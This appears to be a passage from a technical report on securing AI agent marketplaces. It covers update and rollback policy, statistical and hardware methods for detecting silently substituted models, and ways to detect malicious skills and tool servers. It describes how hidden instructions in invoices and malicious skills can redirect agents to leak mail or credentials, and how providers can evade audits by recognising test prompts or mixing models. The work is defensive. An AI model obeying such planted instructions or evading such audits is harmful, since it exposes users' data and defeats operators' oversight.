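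This rule would have missed postmark-mcp, which already had permission to send email and needed nothing more to copy it to the attacker. An operator should therefore also require a new approval for:

- a new owner or signing key
- a new outside address or recipient
- a changed tool description
- a new dependency

People who see an approval box every day tend to stop reading it. As a compromise, Fogel suggests that when a tool's definition changes, the runtime should show the change and require approval before the tool can influence sensitive actions such as reading credentials or sending email. The operator can also review a change once for all its users, which is more realistic than expecting each of them to compare two versions of a description.

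### Automatic, delayed and staged updates

The best argument for automatic updates is that most people are slow to install fixes themselves. With the flaw in the four coding agents, this delay was dangerous because marketplaces could not fully repair it. Anyone who kept an old runtime remained exposed, however carefully they had chosen their plugins.

The same flaw also shows the danger of automatic updates, since the affected agents could install an attacker's replacement for a trusted plugin without the user doing anything. Automatic updates deliver whatever the publisher releases, so a publisher who turns malicious, or an attacker who takes over a publisher's account, can reach every installation within hours.

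One compromise is to delay automatic updates for a few days in the hope that somebody finds a bad version first. This would have worked against the two malicious PyPI packages in the Paperclip campaign, which researchers caught within two hours. A week's delay would not have protected people from the malicious skills, which stayed listed for 22 days. Delays also work less well if detection depends on people using the new version and everybody waits for others to try it first.

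Security fixes need an exemption from the delay. The operator has to decide which updates qualify, because an attacker could label a malicious version as an urgent fix.

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a small share of installations, watches for problems, and then expands the release. To do this, the operator needs a host runtime that lets it choose which devices receive which version. A marketplace that only offers files for download can't do this, and the publisher controls the release of a remote tool server. The first group should be a random sample, because volunteers may use different devices from other users or notice problems sooner.

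### A faulty release to 100,000 installations

Suppose a package has 100,000 installations and the operator discovers a fault in its new version after 24 hours. An immediate full release sends that version to every installation at once, while a staged release starts with only 1%, or 1,000 installations.

| | Immediate full release | 1% first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Installations with the faulty version | 100,000 | 1,000 |
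| Installation-hours before discovery | 2,400,000 | 24,000 |
| Installations that avoid the fault | 0 | 99,000 |

The staged release reduces exposure by 99%. However, if the fault steals credentials as soon as the package starts, the number of installations matters more than the hours of exposure, and 1,000 users still need help.

The comparison assumes that the operator finds the fault equally quickly in both cases, but a smaller group produces fewer reports. Suppose the fault causes a visible problem on one installation in 1,000 each day. A full release would produce about 100 reports on the first day. The 1% stage would produce about one on average, with a 63% chance of at least one. If the problem appears on one installation in 10,000, the chance of any report from the 1% stage that day falls to about 10%. An operator that treated a day without reports as proof of safety would then usually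 release the fault to everybody. Adding a second stage of 10% would raise the chance of a report to 63% in a day, while 90,000 installations still had the old version.

The operator's choice of tests at each stage also matters. Kang and Wang require repeated evaluations and a person's approval before a version moves from limited to general use. In their small trial with simulated data, an agent based on Amazon's Nova Pro model scored 0.73 for helpfulness in single exchanges, just above the required 0.70, but 0.22 in longer conversations. A first stage with only short tasks would have missed this problem. Malicious publishers can also wait, as AIR did when it left its page unchanged until the skill had spread.

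Staging an update that fixes a vulnerability leaves the other 99,000 installations vulnerable for another day. Suppose one release in 200 is malicious and would compromise every installation that received it within the day. Holding back an installation for that day then avoids a 0.5% risk of compromise. If attackers are already compromising more than 0.5% of vulnerable installations a day, and the update would stop them, the operator should release it to everyone immediately. If nobody is exploiting the vulnerability yet, the operator should probably still keep the update in the first stage for a day.

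### When rollback restores an old vulnerability

Rollback replaces a faulty version with an earlier one. It is usually the quickest repair because the operator already has the old files and knows how they behave, but it brings back any faults that the newer version fixed.

Suppose hidden text in an invoice can cause version 1.4 of the invoice add-on to save confidential emails to the shared folder, which some suppliers can open. Version 1.5 fixes this but sometimes records the same invoice twice. If the operator returns everyone to 1.4, the duplicates stop but the vulnerability returns. The risk may be greater than before, because attackers can compare the two versions to find what 1.5 fixed.

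The operator would do better to ask the publisher for version 1.5.1, which combines the older invoice code with the security fix, or to suspend the add-on until that version is ready. Suspension interrupts the finance team's work, but duplicate records are easier to correct than leaked mail.

Attackers can misuse old versions too. The signature on version 1.4 remains valid after 1.5 is released, so an attacker who can interfere with a download could supply the older, vulnerable files and pass the signature check. The release record should therefore state the oldest version that is safe to run, and the runtime should block anything older. When 1.5 fixes the email leak, the operator raises that minimum from 1.3 to 1.5. The runtime must also store the highest minimum it has received, or the attacker could supply an old record along with the old files.

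Kang and Wang's registry keeps a replaced version available with a warning, with a 30-day grace period in one example. The version can return to full use if it passes the registry's tests again. This suits a version replaced for poor performance, but the tests cover qualities such as correctness, speed and harmful output, not known vulnerabilities. A version with a serious security flaw could pass them all, so the operator needs to record why it replaced each version and block vulnerable ones from returning.

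Rollback also does not undo what the faulty version has already done. Returning from postmark-mcp 1.0.16 to 1.0.15 would have stopped further copying, but the attacker would have kept every email already copied, including any passwords in them. If the tool server is remote, the operator cannot restore the earlier code. The operator can block calls from its own runtime to the server until the publisher repairs it, then review the tools again before allowing them.

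## Detecting a silent change of model

An agent's behaviour depends on its AI model as well as its package, and the model usually runs on somebody else's server. Suppose version 1.4 of the invoice add-on includes an agent that sends each invoice to a model the publisher rents from another company. The package contains the model's name and address, but not the model itself. If that company starts serving a different model, the add-on may misread totals or follow instructions hidden in an invoice that it would previously have ignored. Checking file hashes won't detect the change, because the package's files are the same.

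The release record lists only the model that the publisher declared, so it can't reveal a silent change. An operator can test the declaration by comparing the model's current answers with its earlier ones, or with those of a trusted copy. These tests take few resources, but they can only show that the answers differ. Hardware attestation can show which model a server loaded, but the large model providers do not yet offer it with their ordinary services.

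### Who can change the model, and how

| Change | Who can make it | Is the declared model still correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another model | Publisher | No |
| Putting a new model behind an old name | Model provider | The name is, but the model is different |
| Serving a cheaper model | Reseller, perhaps without the publisher's knowledge | No |
| Compression | Whoever runs the model | Yes, unless the record states the precision |
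| Fine-tuning | Publisher, provider or reseller | Only as a description of the original model |
| New system prompt | Publisher, provider or reseller | Yes |

A provider can announce a model change publicly and still surprise the people who depend on the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, which hosts models. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. An agent that requested the old model by name would have kept working, but on the new model and with no change to its package. If the agent's publisher missed the announcement, the marketplace and the users would not have heard about it either.

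Providers also change models by accident. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that even routine operations can change what an address serves while the provider still considers it the same model.

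Resellers have a stronger motive to deceive, because they can charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that resold access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they sent the requests. They tested 24 endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) from three of these services, and 11 failed a check that compares a model's answers with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that poor results alone don't prove substitution, since an unstable service can also produce them.

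Compression, or quantisation, stores a model's numbers with less precision, for example in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples. Changing the system prompt does not alter the model itself but can change its behaviour just as much. Changed system prompts altered the Grok chatbot on the social network X three times in 2025. Its developer blamed the changes on rogue employees or bad updates.

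A skill runs on whichever model the user's agent uses, so a user who switches models may change how the skill behaves. The operator can record which models it tested the skill on, but cannot declare one model that every user will have.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

Asking an agent which model it runs on is an unreliable way to detect a change. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three non-Llama models a system prompt identifying them as Meta's Llama, and the models usually repeated the claim. Even without that prompt, models typically identified only their family and developer, and could not reliably report their size or whether they had been compressed.

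Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole samples of answers instead. A model gives varied answers to the same prompt, so a single mismatch means little, but the overall pattern of its answers is fairly distinctive. Their test works as follows:

1. The tester chooses a set of prompts, such as 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
2. The tester sends each prompt about ten times to the endpoint and ten times to a trusted copy of the declared model, with the same settings.
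3. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same character.
4. The program adds the average match within the endpoint's answers to the average match within the trusted copy's answers, then subtracts twice the average match between the two groups.
5. The program repeats the calculation many times on pairs of samples that both come from the trusted copy, which shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.

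Suppose answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average. If answers from the endpoint and the trusted copy also match in 12, the result is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, and the test finds no difference. If they match in only 8, the result is 12 + 12 − 16 = 8. The tester rejects the endpoint if an unchanged model would rarely produce a result that large by chance. The tester must decide in advance what counts as rare, which sets the false-alarm rate. At a 1% level, the test wrongly flags about one unchanged model in 100.

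In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models, and flagged 11 as different from Meta's versions. Each audit cost less than $1. They flagged an endpoint only if at least half of ten test runs found a difference, and only if it differed from Meta's model at both of the precision levels they used. Some of the differences were as large as those between Llama and another company's model. The results are more than two years old and do not show why the endpoints differed. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, though the company did not see the work before publication.

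The share of real changes the test detects, called its power, depends heavily on the kind of change. When testers could see the exact units of text the model produced, the median power against compression and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text) was 77%. Commercial services often return only plain text, which makes changes harder to detect. On plain text, the test always detected a switch from Llama 3.1 8B to a model outside the Llama family. It detected 75% of switches to the larger Llama 3.1 70B, but only 7% of cases of 8-bit compression.

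### The rank-based test

Repeating the same prompt ten times is an unusual way to use a model, and a dishonest provider could notice it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, developed a test that sends each prompt only once:

1. The tester sends 100 prompts from real conversations to the endpoint.
2. The trusted copy answers each prompt 100 times on the tester's own computer.
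3. A program scores how unexpected each answer is to the trusted copy. At each point in the answer, the copy ranks every possible next word by likelihood. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the words in the answer.
4. For each prompt, the program calculates the share of the copy's 100 answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer. It breaks ties at random.
5. The program checks whether the resulting 100 numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.

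If the endpoint runs the declared model, its answer comes from the same source as the trusted copy's answers and is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so the 100 numbers should be evenly spread. If a different model wrote the answers, many of them will be unusual for the trusted copy, and the numbers will bunch together.

The test measures the unevenness with a formula called the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

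ω² = 1/(12n) + the sum, for i = 1 to n, of [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of prompts, and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest of the numbers from step 4. The fraction (2i − 1)/(2n) is where that number would fall if the numbers were evenly spaced. The formula adds up the squared gaps between the actual numbers and these evenly spaced positions.

Suppose the test uses five prompts. For one of them, the endpoint's answer scores higher than 70 of the copy's 100 answers and ties with another 10. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.8, and counts that share of the ties, so the result is (70 + 0.8 × 10)/100 = 0.78. The table shows the five sorted results for an unchanged model and for a substitute.

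| i | Perfect spacing | Unchanged model | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| ω² | | 0.022 | 0.698 |

With five prompts, an unchanged model gives a value above about 0.44 only 5% of the time. The first result is far below this threshold and the second is well above it, so the tester would reject only the substitute. A real audit needs many more prompts because most substitutes differ less than this one.

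Zhu and colleagues compared their test with Gao and colleagues' test, giving each test 100 requests to the endpoint. They varied the share of requests that went to the altered model from none to all, and averaged each test's statistical power across that range. An average near 1 means the test detects the change even when it affects few requests.

| Change | Rank-based test | Output comparison |
|---|---|---|
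| Hidden prompt that removes safety limits | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |
| 4-bit compression | 0.39–0.64 | 0.21–0.63 |
| 8-bit compression | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |

The rank-based test also did better when the provider replaced the model entirely. Both tests mostly missed 8-bit compression. These misses may not matter much for ordinary work, because Cai and colleagues found that 8-bit models generally scored close to the originals on standard benchmarks. An operator that cares about a rare but serious failure, such as obeying a hidden instruction, should test for it directly.

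### Cheaper monitoring between audits

Full daily audits would be expensive for a large marketplace, costing $10,000 a day for 10,000 agents at $1 per audit. Newer methods compare an endpoint's answers with its own past answers to detect any change, which takes far fewer requests.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a single letter, "x", and requests only the first word or word fragment of the answer. Some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely options. These numbers vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, because the provider processes requests in batches and on different machines. The method therefore averages several readings and compares them with earlier ones. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, an hourly check costs about $0.14 per endpoint per year.

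They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method's main weakness is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, returned the probabilities it needs.

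The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of a model's answers. It uses prompts for which two different first words are almost equally likely. With randomness set to its minimum, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it alternates between the two. Even a slight change to the model can make one word more likely, so that the other stops appearing. The tester finds such prompts by sending many short ones three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Each check then needs only 15 requests, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

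Researchers found suitable prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes, including the Together AI redirect, which the public changelog independently confirms.

Both methods compare an endpoint only with its own past, so they cannot detect a substitute model that was already in place when monitoring began. An operator could audit each endpoint against a trusted copy at approval, run smaller checks afterwards, and repeat the full audit when those checks find a change.

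### False alarms across 10,000 agents

A marketplace that tests 10,000 agents every day at a 1% false-alarm rate will get about 100 false alarms a day if none of their models has changed. Over a year, an agent with an unchanged model has a 97% chance of failing at least one test, so suspending every agent that fails would interrupt nearly all honest publishers.

Real changes will be hard to find among the false alarms. The endpoints in the 2025 monitoring study averaged 0.86 suspected changes each per year. At that rate, 10,000 agents with separate endpoints would have about 24 changes a day. Even a test that detected all of them would produce roughly 124 alarms a day, and only about one in five would be real.

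The simplest remedy is to test the flagged agents again with new samples. If chance alone caused the 100 false alarms, a second test at the same 1% false-alarm rate would leave about one, and a third would usually leave none. Retesting only the flagged agents also adds few tests. The disadvantage is that a real change must be detected in every round. A test with 77% power detects a change twice in a row only about 60% of the time, although a changed agent that is missed today will be tested again tomorrow.

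The operator can instead require stronger evidence from each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 10,000 tests a day, an operator who wants the daily chance of any false alarm to stay below 1% would flag only results that chance would produce once in a million tests. This stricter threshold makes real changes harder to detect, so the operator needs larger samples. It also takes more computation, because a program that estimates chance from simulated comparisons needs at least a million of them, rather than 1,000, to recognise a one-in-a-million result.

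Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. It applies the one-in-a-million limit only to the most extreme result, then divides 0.01 by 9,999 to set the limit for the next, by 9,998 for the one after, and so on until a result misses its limit.

Monitoring over several days can also filter out brief disturbances. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change as lasting only if the endpoint had been stable for at least four days before it and remained different for at least four days after, and eight changes met this rule. But waiting four days to confirm a change would leave users with a harmful new model in the meantime. An operator should apply the rule to unexplained statistical differences, not to an agent that has started leaking data.

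Many agents share the same models, so the operator can also run fewer tests by testing each endpoint once and applying the result to every agent that uses it. The operator should still test some agents separately, because a reseller could treat customers differently.

None of these corrections helps when the outputs really do differ but the model hasn't changed. In one test by Zhu and colleagues, the output comparison flagged a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, and when the researchers restored it, the detection rate fell to 21%. Repeating the test without restoring the space would have kept producing the same false alarm.

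### What can hide a change or imitate one

To test a served model against a trusted copy, the operator can run its own copy if the developer lets anyone download the model. If the model is closed, the operator can check a reseller against the developer's official service. The operator has no independent reference for the official service itself, so it can only compare that service's current outputs with its earlier ones.

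Honest providers may also add a short system prompt, discourage repeated words or adjust how random the answers are. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, calibrated the output comparison and the rank-based test to tolerate these settings. With 200 requests, neither could then detect a provider that sent 10% of requests to another model.

*API-TAIL* proposes a test for this situation. The test scores how unlikely each answer is according to a trusted copy of the model, then adjusts the copy's randomness setting so that the answers look as normal as possible overall. This cancels differences that affect every answer. The test then counts the answers that still look very unusual, which are more likely to have come from another model. It detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons, and wrongly flagged each honest endpoint at most 7% of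 the time. In one comparison, it completely missed the substitute, which was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. An older release from the same developer is one of the likelier substitutes, so passing the test is weak evidence that no such substitution occurred.

The tests above send prompts directly to a model, but a marketplace may be able to reach only the finished agent, whose own instructions and tools can interfere with the test. When a tester sends the invoice add-on a fragment of a Wikipedia article, the agent adds its own instructions and may reply that it found no invoice. Every model might give that reply, so it would not help the tester detect a change of model. The operator could ask the publisher for direct access to the model, but a dishonest publisher could provide the genuine model for testing and use another for customers.

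*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests which tools a model chooses instead of what it writes. The test gives the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar event, and records which one it picks. Different models tend to pick different tools. With 20 such tasks and 50 attempts at each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of models tested, for under $1 per endpoint.

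Tool choices also depend less on system prompts. In 15 trials, Wang and colleagues added a system prompt but left the model unchanged. Their tool-choice method wrongly reported a different model once, compared with eight times for the rank-based test and ten for the output comparison. Even a system prompt containing only a space caused a false alarm in the output comparison for three of the five models. The trials used only five small models, so the 7% error rate for tool choices is a rough estimate.

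This method also needs direct access, because the tester has to supply the tools. An operator that can reach only the finished agent could adapt the method by building its own copy of the agent, with the same instructions and tools but a model it trusts. It would then give both agents the same test invoices and compare their tool calls. The publisher would have to share its instructions, and an ordinary difference between the two setups could cause a false alarm.

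Finally, a dishonest provider can try to recognise the tests, so that it could send well-known test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Ordinary-looking prompts make this harder, although Zhu and colleagues did not check whether a provider could still recognise theirs. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping some tests private and replacing them regularly. When they trained a small model to imitate a larger one on 48 tasks, it passed those tasks but failed on 12 new ones.

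A provider can also avoid detection by mixing the two models, even if it can't tell which requests are tests. In the tool-choice test, the mix passed as GPT-5.4 once GPT-5.4 handled 40% of requests, so a reseller could have sent the other 60% to the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini. Tests with more requests would make this harder but cost more.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation checks what a server has loaded instead of judging its answers. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. At startup, the hardware hashes the software and model files and signs the result. The operator checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected values.

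A valid attestation shows that the environment loaded a particular program and set of model files. It would reveal compression, fine-tuning or a complete replacement of the model, since each changes the files. It would reveal a new system prompt only if the measured software included the prompt. It does not show that the model behaves safely, and the operator has to trust the hardware manufacturer.

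The slowdown seems acceptable. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 processor with and without the protection. With one request at a time, the protected server produced about 15% less text per second. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a commercial provider works, the drop was only about 3%, although users waited 16% longer for the first word. The researchers did not test a large model spread across many processors, where the slowdown could be different.

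Attestation requires much more cooperation than a statistical test. The model provider has to run suitable hardware and give outsiders access to the signed measurements. Outsiders must also be able to inspect the software that runs the model, and the model's developer has to publish a hash of the genuine files. A reseller that profits from substitution has no reason to take part unless its customers or a marketplace insist.

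According to Ansari, as of September 2026 Google and Amazon offered protected environments on their clouds, but none of the four companies Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic offered attestation through its standard model services. Ansari expects the remaining integration to take two or three years.

A publisher could still show the operator an attested server and send customers' requests elsewhere. To prevent this, each answer would need its own certificate linking it to the model and the request, and the host runtime would have to reject answers without one. Ansari estimates that such certificates need another five to ten years of research. A mathematical proof that a given model produced a given answer would not need special hardware, but producing one for a leading model is still far too slow for commercial use.

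For now, an operator could require attestation only for agents that have dangerous permissions and whose publishers run downloadable models on rented hardware. For most other agents, the operator will have to rely on statistical tests and the publisher's contract.

### Retesting an agent after its model changes

When repeated tests confirm a difference, the operator should first record the date, the endpoint, the answers that failed, and the last date on which the model passed. The operator can then ask the publisher what changed, but should not wait long for an explanation, because the publisher may not know and its provider may refuse to tell it.

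The operator should then rerun the tests that the agent passed at approval, using the endpoint that customers use. These tests matter more than the statistical result, because a large difference in wording does not always mean a large difference in ability. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems, the distance between their answers explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. A new model might phrase everything differently and still match invoices perfectly, or write almost identically but follow a hidden instruction that the old one ignored.

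For the invoice add-on, the tests should include ordinary invoices, damaged ones and invoices with malicious instructions. The operator should run each several times, because an agent that resists an attack once may not resist it again. The results then suggest one of three responses:

- If the agent passes, it can continue. The publisher should correct the declared model, and the operator should start monitoring from a new baseline.
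- If the agent fails only some tasks, or the tests will take several days, the operator can restrict it. The invoice add-on might still suggest matches while a person approves every change to the company's records.
- If the agent leaks data or exceeds its permissions, the operator should suspend it while it applies its wider criteria for stopping a package.

The operator should monitor a publisher more closely if it deliberately hid a model change, even if the agent passes its tests, because the publisher's other declarations may also be false. The operator should be careful about concluding that the publisher acted deliberately, since a reseller may have deceived it.

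The operator should run the same tests when a provider announces a model change, because the announcement doesn't show how the agent will behave with the new model. The operator can follow providers' changelogs and search its release records for every package that declares an affected model. If the provider plans to redirect the old model's name to the new model, as with Together AI's redirects, the operator could test the new model under its own name before the redirect takes effect.

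| Announced change | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|
| New model, new version or redirected name | All approval tests |
| Fine-tuning | All approval tests, since further training can weaken safety behaviour |
| Compression | A sample of ordinary tasks and all security tests |
| New system prompt | Tests of instructions, permissions and resistance to attack |
| New hardware or serving software | A statistical comparison first, then approval tests if it finds a difference |

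A publisher should give the operator enough notice to finish these tests before customers receive the new model. If a provider withdraws a model at short notice, the operator can restrict the agent until the results arrive. The maker of a host runtime should also tell marketplaces when the runtime's default model changes, so that they can retest their most widely used skills.

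## Detecting misbehaviour in installed agents

File hashes and model tests can show an operator that something has changed, but a package can do harm without changing. The invoice add-on could pass both checks while copying confidential mail to a stranger. To detect this, the operator needs evidence of what the package does, and much of that evidence is on users' devices.

The table lists the main sources of evidence, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

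| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses | Can the operator collect it from someone else's device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated file scans | Known malware, suspicious code and instructions | Harm that depends on later downloads | Not needed; the operator scans its own copy |
| Isolated test runs | What the package does when an agent uses it | Attacks that wait for a date, place or later session | Not needed; the operator uses its own machines |
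| Network destinations | Contact with undeclared or known malicious servers | Theft through services the package may use | Only through the host runtime or an employer's network |
| Activity logs | The sequence of actions behind an incident | Programs that run outside the host runtime | Only if the runtime keeps a log and the user agrees to send it |
| Decoy credentials | Stolen credentials that somebody tries to use | Misuse of genuine access | Yes, once somebody has planted the decoy |
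| Reports | Harm that people notice | Silent theft | Yes, if people know where to send them |

These sources work best against malicious packages, which often share code, instructions or servers. A benign agent that misunderstands its task has no such signature, so somebody has to compare its actions with what the user allowed and wanted.

### Scanning files and running packages in isolation

An operator can scan its own copy of a package as often as it likes, which is useful because defenders keep learning about new malicious domains and techniques after the package is approved.

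Scans can also be very cheap. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) had a small language model read each skill while a program measured which passages received the most weight in the model's calculations. A larger model then judged only the top five passages. Scanning 134,934 skills this way cost about $34 in fees for the larger model. At that price, a marketplace of the same size could scan every skill daily for about $12,000 a year in those fees.

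The main weakness of file scans is that harmful and harmless skills can look alike. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, reports that scans repeatedly raise false alarms when a skill reads its own API key and calls its own service. Credential theft involves the same two steps, but the key goes to somebody else.

An isolated test run can show where the key goes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, combined scans with test runs in four steps:

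1. They collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two community catalogues, skills.rest and skillsmp.com.
2. They searched the files for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to find manipulative instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.
3. They ran every candidate in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds, with fake API and SSH keys for it to steal. They recorded its network traffic, file access and system calls, and 762 candidates did something suspicious.
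4. Two researchers independently reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The catalogues removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. One publisher had produced 85 of them from a template that impersonated well-known brands.

A 60-second run misses attacks that start only on a certain date, on a production server or in a second session. Some malware also checks whether it is in a container and, if so, does nothing malicious. Longer and more realistic runs help. Zenity (2026) offers a free service in which a live agent uses the skill among realistic bait files and credentials. The company says it found a malicious skill that had been installed more than 250,000 times over several months without being detected.

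Test runs also go out of date. A test run of AIR's web-design skill would have found nothing wrong until AIR replaced the page the skill fetched, so the operator has to repeat test runs as well as scans.

### Network destinations

A host runtime or a company firewall can record which servers a package contacts and compare them with the destinations in its release record. Liu and colleagues found that 115 of the 157 malicious skills did things their descriptions didn't mention. Undocumented network addresses made up 47% of this hidden behaviour, a much larger share than disguised code.

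Checking where an agent sends its requests can also reveal an attack that involves no suspicious files or commands. Etteib and colleagues describe a stock-analysis skill that sent every request through a server controlled by the attacker, who could read the requests and alter the answers.

After confirming that a package is malicious, an operator can search all the others for the domain it uses. Etteib and colleagues found five groups of skills, 19 skills in total, in which the skills used the same servers although their authors appeared unrelated.

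The method fails when a package steals data through a service it is supposed to use. postmark-mcp sent hidden copies of emails through the same email service as the genuine messages, so its list of destinations would have looked normal.

### A minimal activity log

An activity log records what an agent did before it contacted a destination. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) confirmed attacks in test runs by recording network connections, file access and the programs that the agent started. A marketplace log could record the same events in enough detail to answer Bouzoukas's four questions about what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it stopped.

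Suppose the invoice add-on reads a message and then uploads the attachment to an undeclared server. The log entry for the upload might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:02:31 |
| Package | Invoice add-on 1.4 and its file hash |
| Model | Name and version that the runtime requested |
| Task | Random number shared by all actions from the same request |
| Action | Network upload, 240 kilobytes |
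| Permission | None for this destination |
| Target | The server's domain; for files and mail, only a general category |
| Result | Completed |

The log also needs an entry whenever the package starts, stops or changes status. It leaves out prompts, message text, file names and recipients. The operator could still see, for example, that the package read mail and then uploaded 240 kilobytes to an unknown server, which is enough to justify an investigation.

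The runtime has to write the log, because a malicious package could falsify its own. The runtime's log may still miss a separate program that the package installs, such as the credential stealer in the Paperclip campaign. Guo and colleagues avoided this gap by monitoring every program that the agent started, directly or indirectly. On a user's laptop, such monitoring requires deeper access than many people would want to give a marketplace.

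Sending even this short log to the marketplace would reduce users' privacy. The log would show when somebody works and which services they use, and a single domain could reveal that they are a patient at a particular clinic. Hashing email addresses would not hide them reliably, since anyone can hash a list of known addresses and look for matches. The marketplace may also leak what it collects. *Context Matters* found that ClawHub's programming interface exposed the email addresses behind publishers' GitHub accounts, although its website did not show them.

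### Three ways to collect evidence from users' devices

With on-device checks, the runtime downloads a list of malicious hashes, domains and behaviours and looks for them locally. Nothing about the user has to leave the device, so the checks can be on by default. However, they find only known attacks, attackers can study the list, and the operator doesn't learn how many devices are affected.

Aggregated reporting gives the operator totals without reliable information about any one person. In a method called randomised response, each device answers a question such as "Did this add-on contact an undeclared server?" The device answers truthfully with probability one half, and otherwise answers yes or no at random. A yes proves little about a particular user, but the operator can still learn from the total.

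Suppose 10,000 installations report. If none contacted an undeclared server, about 2,500 will send a yes by chance, and the total will usually fall within 90 of that figure. If 500 contacted one, the expected total rises to 2,750, well outside that range. If only 50 did, it rises to 2,525, which the operator could not distinguish from chance. Aggregated reporting can therefore detect widespread attacks but misses those aimed at a small number of installations.

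Opt-in collection provides full logs from volunteers, which an investigator can use to reconstruct an attack. But if 1% of users volunteer at random and an attacker targets 50 installations, there is only about a 40% chance that any victim is a volunteer. Real volunteers may also be more careful than other users, or less likely to work with confidential material.

An operator could run checks on every device, use aggregated reports to notice unusual behaviour, and ask for full logs only from people who use a suspect version. The runtime would need to keep recent logs on the device, perhaps for 30 days, so that they still exist when the operator asks for them.

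### Decoy credentials and reports

A decoy credential is a fake password or key that no legitimate program has a reason to use. When somebody tries it, the issuing service sends an alert. In the Paperclip campaign, the attacker quickly tested some of the stolen credentials, so a decoy among them might have exposed the theft within hours.

Decoys produce few false alarms, although a security tool that searches for exposed keys might trigger one. They cannot detect an agent that misuses its real access, such as one that forwards mail it is allowed to read. If several packages can read the same decoy, the alert won't show which one took it, so the runtime should give each package a different one. A marketplace should plant decoys only with the agreement of the user or employer, who might otherwise mistake them for real accounts.

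Investigating a report takes much more work than receiving one. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends linking each report to the agent's recorded actions, then ranking reports by frequency and business impact. This works for ordinary faults, but ranking by frequency would be a mistake for suspected theft, because one researcher with good evidence may be the only person who has noticed it. A marketplace needs a separate, faster route for reports of theft, and it should check the evidence before acting, since a competitor could report a harmless package.

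### Why counts of malicious skills differ

Several teams searched large collections of skills in 2026 and reached very different totals. Besides the work by Liu and Etteib, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) examined skills, mostly from ClawHub, for the security company Snyk. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) scanned seven catalogues with a tool that traces how data moves between a skill's instructions, code and settings.

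| Study | Skills examined | Flagged skills | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 4,287 | 157 (0.16%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 534 | 76 (1.9%) |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | 359 | 131 (0.10%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 | 620 | 400 (0.27%) |

Part of the difference comes from the samples. The Snyk team worked in early February, when ClawHub was small and attackers were flooding it with uploads. Liu and colleagues collected skills in January from catalogues that gather material from across GitHub.

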